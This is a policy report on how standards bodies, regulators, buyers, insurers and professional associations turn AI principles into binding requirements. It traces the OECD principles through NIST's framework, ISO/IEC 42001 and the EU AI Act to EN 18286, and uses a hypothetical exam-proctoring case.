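# How standards bodies, regulators, government buyers, insurers and professional associations turn AI principles into binding requirements

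## AI principles, the institutions that apply them, and how a rule comes to bind

An AI principle is a short statement of a value that AI should respect, such as fairness or transparency, with no test for whether anyone has met it. Companies, campaign groups and governments have written many. The first set agreed among governments was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. A bank or hospital that tries to follow these principles soon faces questions that the text leaves open: which groups of people to compare, how many errors are too many, what to write down and who gets to read it. Standards bodies, sector regulators, government buyers, insurers and professional associations answer such questions, and several of them can make an organisation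 lose money for getting an answer wrong.

### The OECD principles

After the revision of May 2024 the five principles are, in shortened form:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality.
2. Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. Those who build and run AI should respect these values and the rule of law at every stage and put safeguards in place, such as human oversight.
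3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI. Those whom it harms should get enough information to challenge the output.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them.
5. Accountability. Those who build and run AI should answer for how it works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage risk throughout.

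A second part of the text contains five recommendations on national policy, such as investing in research. The text lists "fairness" alongside non-discrimination, dignity, diversity, social justice and labour rights, but doesn't define it. It also combines duties to achieve a result with duties to follow a procedure, since a system should be safe and its operator should apply a systematic approach to risk. A company that writes risk procedures is therefore doing only part of what governments agreed on.

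Ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it. By December 2023 eight countries outside the OECD had joined its 38 members, according to a report to the organisation's Council (OECD, 2024): Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD's overview page gives the total as 47, including the European Union, but seems to leave out Saudi Arabia, which joined in June 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI*, 2025). The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) lists the 38 members, the EU and nine other countries.

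Governments that joined the OECD AI Principles took on no legal obligation. The principles are a Recommendation, which, unlike an OECD Decision, does not bind members and amounts to a political commitment to do one's best. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, presents this as an advantage, since each government can fit the principles to its own circumstances at a pace it can manage. Many of the duties also carry a qualifier, such as "appropriate to the context" or "where feasible and useful", which a government or company that does little can often cite as justification.

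The OECD also avoided the word "ethics", because it believed ethics vary with culture, and chose terms it considered more specific, such as fairness and transparency. That reasoning is only partly convincing because, as Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, discrimination law also varies widely between countries. They see no universal formula for a fair procedure or outcome.

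In 2019, governments with quite different plans for regulating AI backed the OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence. Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* quotes Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, on the need for "flexible, light touch policy environments". The European Commission also backed the principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and in 2021 it proposed a binding law, the EU AI Act.

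Non-binding texts can still influence law. AIhub notes that the OECD's earlier Privacy Guidelines underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. For AI, lawmakers seem to have borrowed most directly from the OECD's definition of an AI system, which appears in both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the OECD's 2024 report. Governments have used the five values mostly in national strategies and guidelines.

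### The institutions in between

Intermediary institutions stand between those who set a principle or law and those who must follow it. They interpret the principle or law, specify what it requires, or check whether it is being followed. This report covers five kinds: standards bodies, regulators, government buyers, insurers and professional associations.

- Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring experts together to agree on documents with requirements or guidance for building, testing or managing a technology.
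- Sector regulators license and inspect the firms of one industry, such as banking or medicine, and decide how its existing rules apply to AI.
- Government buyers write conditions into the tenders and contracts through which public agencies acquire AI.
- Insurers decide which losses from AI they will pay for, at what price and on what conditions.
- Professional associations, together with the licensing bodies of their professions, set rules of conduct for people such as doctors, lawyers and engineers.

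These institutions write two broad types of standard. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026), a chapter that draws on more than 500 AI standards, distinguishes process-based standards, which require an organisation to follow set procedures, from outcome-based standards, which require a system to reach a set level of performance. Procedures are fairly easy to audit, but a company can follow them as a box-ticking exercise. Outcome standards leave more room for different methods, but they are harder to audit and easier to game. Schiff's example of a process-based standard is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide that American legislators often refer to. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, is also process-based.

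### How a text comes to bind

Most of these documents are voluntary, and few organisations adopt them without outside pressure. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who described low take-up and blamed weak incentives. A requirement is binding when someone can impose consequences for breaching it. A text can become binding in six ways.

| Route | How it works | Who can impose what cost |
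|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | The European Commission requests a "harmonised standard" to support an EU law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that whoever follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. | Public authorities: fines, or an order to take the product off the market |
| Safe harbour | A statute protects or favours those who follow a named standard or framework. | Usually an attorney general: penalties for those outside the harbour |
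| Contract term | A buyer makes the requirement part of the deal. | The buyer: a lost bid, withheld payment, termination |
| Insurance condition | An insurer ties cover to a practice, or attaches an endorsement, a form that adds, limits or removes cover. | The insurer: a higher premium, a refused claim, no renewal |
| Professional licence | A licensing body makes a rule of conduct a condition of practising. | The licensing body: reprimand, suspension, loss of the licence |
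| Supervision | An authority examines the firms it licenses against its rules and guidance. | The supervisor: orders, fines, limits on business, loss of the licence |

A harmonised standard is formally voluntary. A company may meet the law another way, but it must then show that its approach is good enough, and the cost and risk of doing so push it towards the standard. Only standards that have gone through the European procedure have this effect. The International Chamber of Commerce notes that other international standards remain voluntary in Europe unless the European standards bodies recognise them.

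Safe harbours are more common in American states. National Law Review reports that the Texas AI governance act gives companies 60 days to cure a violation, with penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for violations that could have been cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for those that could not. According to The Texas Lawbook, a company has a defence if it discovers the violation through testing, feedback, or substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. NIST cannot fine anyone for ignoring that profile, but following it can help a company avoid a penalty in Texas.

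A legislature can withdraw the legal weight it has given a standard, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it repealed its original AI act before the act took effect. The act would have required companies that used AI for consequential decisions about people to take "reasonable care", which they could have demonstrated with a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Duties of disclosure and record-keeping remain and apply from January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation that only the attorney general can seek, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* sets out. With no duty of care to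 prove it has met, a company gains much less in Colorado from following NIST's framework.

A contract binds only those who sign it, but a large buyer can influence companies far up its supply chain. Roberts and Ziosi describe sectors in which a few dominant firms change how their suppliers behave by demanding certification, which is an outside auditor's written finding that an organisation meets a standard. They expect less of this for AI, because so many industries buy the same models that no single buyer has as much influence. The OECD (2026) is more hopeful, writing in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that business customers increasingly make AI risk management part of procurement. Governments are large buyers too, and the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, would like them to use market-driven standards in their tenders instead of their own requirements.

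Losing a professional licence penalises the individual, and a doctor cannot pass that loss on to the hospital. Supervision applies to the firm, and even guidance without statutory force can influence a bank that expects another examination next year. An insurer can act when it sells the cover and when a claim arrives. If it refuses the claim, an injured third party may go uncompensated because the defendant cannot pay. The routes also combine, as in Texas, where state agencies can in some circumstances suspend a company's licence when the attorney general recommends it.

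### Who decides what the rule means

In *Enriching the RIT framework* (2017), Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal argued that regulation involves three parties, a regulator, an intermediary and a target, rather than the usual two, a rule-maker and those who must follow the rule. The regulator brings in the intermediary to supply something it lacks, such as staff on the ground, expertise, independence or public trust. The intermediary then interprets the rule, advises the target, monitors it, sometimes punishes it, and reports back on what does not work. The vaguer the rule, the more the intermediary has to interpret, and when a rule is as vague as the OECD principles, the intermediary is making rules of its own.

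Standards bodies fit the model easily, and Roberts and Ziosi describe them in these terms. The other institutions fit less well. A government buyer is both regulator and customer, a professional association is made up of the people it regulates, and an insurer has its own money at stake.

The model is most useful for analysing capture, where one party dominates another. Targets can capture an intermediary, most easily when they pay for the audit and can choose among auditors. In 2012 a fire in Karachi killed more than 250 people in a factory that accredited private auditors had recently certified. Intermediaries can also capture the regulator. Inspection firms prefer desk audits to field audits, which cost more and give less consistent results, so they press for requirements that an auditor can check on paper. Abbott and colleagues therefore stress how intermediaries get their role and who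 selects them.

This leads to testable predictions about AI. When an organisation chooses and pays its own checker, requirements should drift towards what can be confirmed by reading documents, and adverse findings should be rare. Findings should be harsher when a buyer or supervisor does the checking at its own expense.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes how organisations shape the meaning of the laws they have to obey. The process starts with a broad law, for instance against discrimination at work, that does not specify what counts as compliance. Employers respond with structures such as an anti-harassment policy or a grievance procedure, which their lawyers and personnel managers come to treat as compliance. When disputes reach court, judges find the same structures in one company after another and begin to take them as a sign that the employer did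 not discriminate.

Edelman and her co-authors tested this in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such structures over the period, and ultimately inferred nondiscrimination from their mere presence. The opinions are good evidence of how judges reasoned but weaker evidence of what happened in the workplaces, because they don't show how often employers who won had in fact discriminated.

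Two papers object to this account. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) gives regulators a larger role and treats the meaning of an open-ended term as constructed jointly by firms and regulators. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, asks when symbolic structures might work after all. For example, a grievance procedure is more than symbolic if employees use it and managers fear it.

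*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) observes that people inside companies are the first to determine what compliance means, and concludes that the same is true of AI policy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies satisfy a regulator with committees and documents but leave their products unchanged. Many of the papers it covers also indicate that companies change their behaviour in anticipation of a rule, so they may begin to shape what compliance means well before any court hears a case.

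Safe harbours and presumptions of conformity could speed this up. The judges in Edelman's sample came to accept the employers' structures over decades, whereas a legislature that names a framework in a statute tells the courts to give it weight immediately. If Edelman's theory also holds for AI, regulators, courts, buyers and insurers should come to accept a policy, a committee or a certificate as sufficient proof, and seldom ask for figures on how a system affected people. Cases in which an organisation had the expected policies, committees and certificates but still lost would count against the theory.

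### Five ways a principle can change

The five terms below classify what can happen to a principle on its way to becoming a binding requirement. The classification is a tool for the comparisons that follow and does not come from the literature. One requirement can fall under several terms.

- Omission: part of the principle has no counterpart in the requirement. Under the OECD principles people should be able to challenge an output that harms them, and a standard has no clause on challenges.
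- Narrowing: the requirement covers only a measurable or insurable part of the principle. "Fairness" becomes a comparison of hiring rates.
- Replacement by procedure: a duty to reach a result becomes a duty to document or review. A company that had to make its system safe now has to file a risk assessment.
- Change of protected party: a rule meant to protect affected people comes to protect the organisation, the buyer or the insurer. A vendor must cover a city's legal costs if its software discriminates, and the residents it turned away get nothing.
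- Non-application: the requirement exists, but those it was written for do not apply it, or nobody enforces it. A hospital requires its doctors to check every AI reading, and no one looks at whether they do.

People disagree about such losses even when the same organisation wrote both texts. The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies has six steps, from writing policies to providing a remedy. The OECD says the guidance fills gaps in other frameworks, which cover stakeholder involvement and remediation less fully. But in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch says it is disappointed that the final text does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI.

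Two texts can differ without either being at fault, because specifying a principle means choosing among the things it could mean. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes in either group, yet group B's approval rate is two thirds of group A's. If the lender instead approves 50 from each group, the rates match, but it turns away at least ten people in group A who would have repaid and lends to at least ten in group B who will not. One fairness standard could require equal error rates and another equal approval rates, and in this example no lender could satisfy both without making mistakes on purpose.

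It also matters whether another rule covers what was removed. Colorado's new law no longer refers to algorithmic discrimination, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon point out that the state now leaves the matter to its existing anti-discrimination laws. It is harder to say how well a rejected applicant can prove a case under those laws without the yearly impact assessments that the first act would have produced.

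## Comparing texts: from the OECD principles to the ISO/IEC standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, write AI standards through a joint subcommittee. Comparing these standards with the OECD principles shows which duties a company accepts when it adopts a standard, but not how well it carries them out. Official crosswalks, which are tables that match passages on the same subject in two documents, make the comparison easier. NIST publishes several for its AI Risk Management Framework. Matched passages may not be equally demanding.

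### From the OECD to NIST

The second OECD principle covers human rights, the rule of law and values such as freedom and personal autonomy, as well as fairness.

NIST released its framework in January 2023. It has four functions and seven characteristics of trustworthy AI (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). An organisation sets policies and responsibilities ("govern"), works out how people will use a system and whom it could affect ("map"), tests for and tracks risks ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage"). The characteristics include safety, explainability and fairness "with harmful bias managed".

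That last phrase narrows the OECD principle. In a draft crosswalk, NIST matched the OECD's "human-centered values and fairness" to the fairness characteristic. Human rights appear in the OECD column only in the row on privacy, and social justice, labour rights and inclusive growth do not appear in any row. The draft was written before the EU AI Act became law and uses the OECD's older headings, so it may not reflect NIST's current reading of the principles.

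The framework's detailed lines, which a later NIST crosswalk reproduces, restore some of what the draft left out. They cover diverse teams, environmental impact, and ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. However, an organisation only has to evaluate bias and document the results under the fairness line. A lender that documents a large gap between two groups has done this. It should also prioritise the risk and choose a response under other lines, but it may choose to accept the risk. The safety line is stricter, because the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance.

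### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

Five ISO/IEC documents matter most here:

- ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms and roles.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation manages its AI.
- ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how a system affects people and societies.
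- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that a company can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for ISO/IEC 23894 or 42005, which are only guidance.

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10. They follow the plan-do-check-act cycle that ISO also uses in its quality and information security standards. Clauses 4 to 7 broadly cover planning, clause 8 doing, clause 9 checking and clause 10 acting on the results.

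1. Context (clause 4). The organisation works out what its AI is for, whether it develops, sells or uses it, and which outside matters are relevant, such as the law. It identifies who has a stake in its AI and decides which of their requirements it will address. It also sets the scope of the management system, which may cover only part of the company.
2. Leadership (clause 5). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
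3. Planning (clause 6). The organisation assesses risks, decides how to treat them, assesses the impact of its systems and sets objectives.
4. Support (clause 7). It provides money, competent staff and documentation.
5. Operation (clause 8). It puts the plans into practice and carries out the risk and impact assessments.
6. Performance evaluation (clause 9). It monitors results, audits itself and reports to top management, which reviews the whole system.
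7. Improvement (clause 10). It corrects failures to meet the requirements and removes their causes.

Risk assessment and impact assessment are separate tasks. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. An impact assessment is a formal, documented process in which the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. Because the organisation must address these effects, it cannot stop at describing the harm, but the definition sets no limit on how much harm may remain.

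The organisation chooses controls to treat its risks. These are specific measures, such as keeping event logs or checking data quality. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups. The largest group has nine controls and covers the life cycle of a system, from its specification to its monitoring in use. Resources and data have five controls each, impact assessment and information for interested parties have four each, and policies, the use of AI, and suppliers and customers have three each. The remaining two controls cover internal roles and the reporting of concerns.

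An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it included or left out. It may also add its own controls. ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note that a control may not have the intended effect.

### What an auditor certifies

A company that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body. National accreditation schemes oversee these bodies, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models. A certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and Abbott and colleagues' model predicts a drift under those conditions towards what an auditor can check on paper. ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation may limit this by setting standards for the auditors.

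The certificate confirms that an organisation has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. ISO/IEC 42006 itself makes this clear, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). For AI that controls physical machines, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding a separate technical diagnosis to each audit finding, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify that such machines are safe or secure. The paper applies its method to an incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

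In March 2026, the European standards body CEN approved a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 with no changes to the text. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The European edition is not a harmonised standard, so certification to it does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. European committees are writing a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, to support the act.

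### What happens to fairness and human rights

The table traces four duties from the OECD principles through NIST's framework to the controls of ISO/IEC 42001. The matches between the framework and the controls come from NIST's crosswalk, which uses the final draft of the standard.

| OECD principles | NIST framework | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect fairness and non-discrimination | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Assess impacts on individuals, groups and society | Narrowing to bias, then replacement by procedure |
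| Respect human rights, dignity and labour rights | In the draft crosswalk, human rights appear only under privacy | No control has a heading on human rights | Narrowing, and omission from the headings |
| Give people whom an output harms the information to challenge it | Let users and communities report problems and appeal outcomes | Inform users, report externally, communicate incidents | Information kept; the appeal that NIST added has no counterpart |
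| Pose no unreasonable safety risk | Show that the system is safe and its remaining risk tolerable | Assess risks, test, monitor and keep logs | Partial replacement by procedure |

NIST's crosswalk links fairness only to the two controls on assessing impacts, although the standard also has controls on testing systems and on data quality. A developer would normally need both of these to find out whether a system makes more mistakes with one group than another. The developer can still use them for this purpose, but the crosswalk contains no instruction to do so.

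ISO/IEC 42001 still uses the word "fairness". The introduction names it among the concerns that an organisation's processes should manage, and in the final draft it has its own heading in Annex C, which lists eleven possible objectives, including maintainability and AI expertise. Annex C is "informative", so a company can ignore it and still conform. None of the 38 controls mentions fairness, bias or discrimination in its heading, but the headings are only a rough guide to the detailed guidance beneath them. NIST's match suggests that the guidance on impact assessment does deal with fairness.

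ISO/IEC 22989 includes the people affected by AI in its list of roles, as "AI subjects", alongside developers, customers and regulators. ISO/IEC 42001 adopts this vocabulary. Anyone who feels affected by a decision also counts as an interested party. But the organisation decides which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements to address, so a rejected job applicant may be an interested party without having any say.

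ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk management standard to AI. Its steps include identifying what is of value, what could go wrong and what the consequences would be, then judging how likely that is. NIST's crosswalk for this standard has no line on fairness or rights, but it only matches steps of the risk process to NIST's four broad functions, so it is weak evidence of what the detailed guidance contains. In a process like this, unfair treatment matters if the organisation counts it as a consequence worth assessing.

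Of these texts, ISO/IEC 42005 deals most directly with effects on people. It covers how and when to assess effects on individuals and societies, and how to document them (ISO/IEC, 2025). Züger, State and Winter (2026) point out in *Impact Matters!* that the guidance lists topics such as intended use, foreseeable misuse and effects on affected parties, but no concrete questions. Their audit method has 218 questions on 68 topics, which gives an idea of how much an organisation still has to work out for itself.

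NIST's crosswalk with the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists no match for NIST's items on choosing suitable methods and metrics, or for any of its items on managing risks after the assessment. The second gap exists partly because ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk treatment. The gap on metrics matters more for fairness, because an assessor can conclude that a system may treat some people worse without guidance on how to measure the difference.

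### Two exam-proctoring companies

A hypothetical case shows how much the standard leaves to the organisation. Two companies sell software that watches students through a webcam during an online exam. If the software cannot detect a face, it flags the student as absent, and the student may lose time or be accused of cheating. Both companies know that their software fails more often to detect students with darker skin.

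Company A limits the failure rate to 2% for every skin-tone group. Company B allows up to 10% in any one group, as long as the rate for all students together stays below 2%. Each product then monitors 1,000 students, 900 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Both fail on nine of the lighter-skinned students, or 1%. A's product also fails on two darker-skinned students and B's on ten. The overall failure rates are 1.1% and 1.9%, so both companies meet their own limits, but a darker-skinned student is five times as likely to have trouble with B's product as with A's.

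Both companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation set its own AI objectives as long as they are consistent with its AI policy. Both have assessed the impact on students, recorded the difference between the groups and responded to it. A retrained its software, while B added a human reviewer and a warning in the user manual. An auditor can check that each company followed its process, gave reasons for its choice of controls and corrected any breach of its own limits, but the standard gives the auditor no basis for finding that 10% is too high.

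B could still fail the audit for not following its own system, for example if it had never run the tests by skin tone that its plan required, or had found a rate of 12% and done nothing. A limit of 10% would also be hard to defend if B's AI policy promised equal performance for all students. B could solve that problem by improving the software or, more cheaply, by rewriting the policy.

The law or a university's contract may rule out B's limit. But a university that looks only at the certificates cannot tell the two products apart. To do that, it has to ask for the failure rates for each group.

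### What systematic comparisons add

Schiff's study, from which the previous section took its distinction between process and outcome standards, covers 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a database run by Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Schiff counted the entries by domain, topic, type and issuing body. ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each account for more than 50. Some entries are different versions of the same standard, and others lack data. The count shows how crowded the field is, but Schiff did not compare the clauses of each standard with a principle, so the study does not show what share of the standards turn fairness into a procedure.

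Schiff relies on examples and argument to answer that question. ISO/IEC's technical reports on bias and robustness include expectations about performance, but such documents often don't set numerical thresholds. Bias can mean anything from a difference in false positives to inequality rooted in historical discrimination. A committee that tries to cover all of these meanings writes guidance too vague to apply, but a precise checklist leaves out the context that makes a difference unfair.

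Dhiman's comparison covers fewer texts in more depth. He analysed ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act, together with commentary by practitioners and scholars, then mapped the main concepts across the three and grouped the results. He found that all three cover risk management, transparency, human oversight, the supply chain and the whole life of a system. They differ in legal force, in what they govern and in how they judge risk. For instance, the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk because it is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if a lender using NIST's framework measures only a modest remaining risk.

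Dhiman therefore warns that crosswalks can mislead, because they make the documents look interchangeable. He calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the act "a category error with liability consequences". Dhiman chose and coded the material alone, and another reader might have mapped some passages differently. But the study's main distinction, between governing an organisation and governing a system, is clear from the texts.

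### Whether a standard should set the limit

Some would say that the proctoring case shows a management standard working as intended. Such a standard has to suit a hospital in Norway, a bank in Brazil and a start-up with five employees, which all face different laws and risks. Dhiman similarly writes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

There is also a democratic argument. How many more errors a darker-skinned student should have to put up with is a political question, and if an ISO committee fixed the number, unelected experts would be deciding it for most of the world. Schiff worries that legislators already hand too many such decisions to standards bodies that are fairly opaque and sometimes captured. He thinks formal but qualitative processes, such as human rights impact assessments, may be a workable middle course where numbers cannot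 express the stakes.

This is a good reason for leaving the limit out of the standard, but it assumes that someone else will set one, and often nobody does. Discrimination law may forbid unjustified differences without saying which error rate to compare or how large a gap is too large. A contract may require only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Colorado's original act named algorithmic discrimination as the harm to prevent, but it let companies prove "reasonable care" with frameworks that leave the acceptable level of risk to the organisation and the law. Responsibility for setting the limit could therefore pass from the law to the framework and back again.

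A better standard could let each company set its own limit but require it to publish that limit, its reasons and its error rates by group. Students, universities and regulators could then argue about the limit.

### A definition that survived

The OECD's definition of an AI system shows that wording can pass from a non-binding text into law almost intact. The current version describes a machine-based system that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", works out from its input how to produce results "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which can affect a physical or virtual environment. The AI Act's definition, quoted in full in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), has the same elements in almost the same words.

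The texts differ mainly in how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. The AI Act puts both in the definition itself, under which a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", software that never changes after its release can still count as AI. Nannini and colleagues also read the autonomy clause broadly enough to cover an agent that needs human approval for every action.

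The OECD also borrowed from others. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the act it would adopt in June 2024, the OECD revised its definition to cover implicit objectives and generated content. It also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, partly to align the text with other international processes.

The OECD says that the United States and the United Nations, like the EU and the Council of Europe, use its definition in their laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. The OECD is reporting its own success here, and it counts guidance as well as law.

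A definition is easier to copy than a principle because it settles only what a law covers. Governments can agree that a hiring tool is an AI system and still disagree about what its maker must do. If a legislature copied the word "fairness" into a statute, a regulator or court would still have to decide which differences between groups were unlawful.

### How state law gives a voluntary standard force

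Colorado's repealed act would have accepted both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which a company has to raise and prove itself. The Texas safe harbour remains. One way to qualify is to discover a violation through substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework.

It is not obvious what substantial compliance with that profile means. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a supplement to its framework. It covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions. NIST offers no certificate, and a company that claims to follow the profile has normally assessed itself. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might argue that the standard is a "similar framework", and it could at least cite an outside audit.

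A certificate helps to show that a company had a process for finding discrimination. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company's software discriminated, which is what matters to someone who lost a job or a flat because of it. If courts and attorneys general accept the process as an answer to a complaint about the result, the safe harbour will mainly protect the company rather than the people its software affects, as Edelman's theory predicts.

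It is still hard to judge whether certified companies treat people better in practice. *LAAF* calls the evidence on adoption thin, because accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024 and 2025. Certificates typically last three years, so the earliest come up for renewal in 2027. The number of certificates would show only how popular the standard is. A useful study would track error rates and complaints before and after certification and compare them with those of similar uncertified companies. The first companies to apply may already have been careful, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would probably make the standard look better than it is.

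## Comparing texts: from the EU AI Act to the European standards

The exam-proctoring software from the previous section would be high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists monitoring students during tests among its high-risk uses. The software's maker is a "provider", roughly the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

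These rules are general, and the EU relies on European standards to spell them out. The first standard that supports the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. It is the latest in a series of texts that began with ethics guidelines in 2019 and continued with the Act and a formal request from the European Commission.

### From ethics guidelines to legal requirements

In April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and its guidelines contain seven requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act as building on the group's work.

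The Act applies its strictest rules to two kinds of high-risk system. One is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The other is AI for uses in eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, and Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system.

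| Guidelines of 2019 | Closest requirements for high-risk systems | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) | Narrowing to oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Mostly kept, without thresholds |
| Privacy and data governance | Data governance (10) | Narrowing; data protection law covers much of the rest |
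| Transparency | Logs (12); information for organisations that use the system (13) | Change of protected party |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checking data for bias (10) | Narrowing |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Omission |
| Accountability | Technical documentation (11); quality management (17) | Partial replacement by procedure |

Under Article 10 a provider must look for biases in its data that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. A hiring tool can also be unfair for reasons other than its data, for example because its designers set it to reward careers without gaps. Article 9 partly makes up for Article 10's narrow focus on data, because it requires the provider to manage risks to fundamental rights whatever their cause.

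Article 13 protects deployers, the organisations that use a system. The provider of a credit-scoring tool must tell the bank using it how accurate the tool is, but the article does not entitle the loan applicant to any information. Other parts of the Act require certain notices to the public and give people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but the Commission did not ask for standards on those parts.

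Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act does not set the threshold values, so the provider chooses them unless a standard supplies them.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The first section described the presumption of conformity in outline. EN 18286 is the first AI standard to have gone through the whole procedure.

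1. The Commission writes a request, after consulting the standards bodies, stakeholder organisations and a committee of member states. It made its first request on AI in May 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, replaced it, because the Act now had its final text and the work was running late.
2. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC accept or refuse the request. If they accept, their joint AI committee writes the standard. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft.
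3. National standards bodies comment and vote. CEN sent out the draft of EN 18286 for this "enquiry" in October 2025, a final vote closed in June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said that it publishes a reference to a standard only after a positive assessment.
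5. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026.
6. A provider follows the standard, and the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The last step shifts the burden of proof on conformity from the provider to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The authorities can still disprove conformity, for instance by showing that a system fails in a way the law forbids. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not shift the burden of proof.

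Each standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the relevant requirements the standard leaves out. This prevents a company from presenting conformity with one standard as conformity with the whole Act.

Standards with this much legal weight should be open to the people they affect, but Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission accepts in its request for the new standards that people may apply to see them. A student flagged by proctoring software could therefore ask to see the standard the software's maker followed, though few students would know they can.

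### What EN 18286 covers

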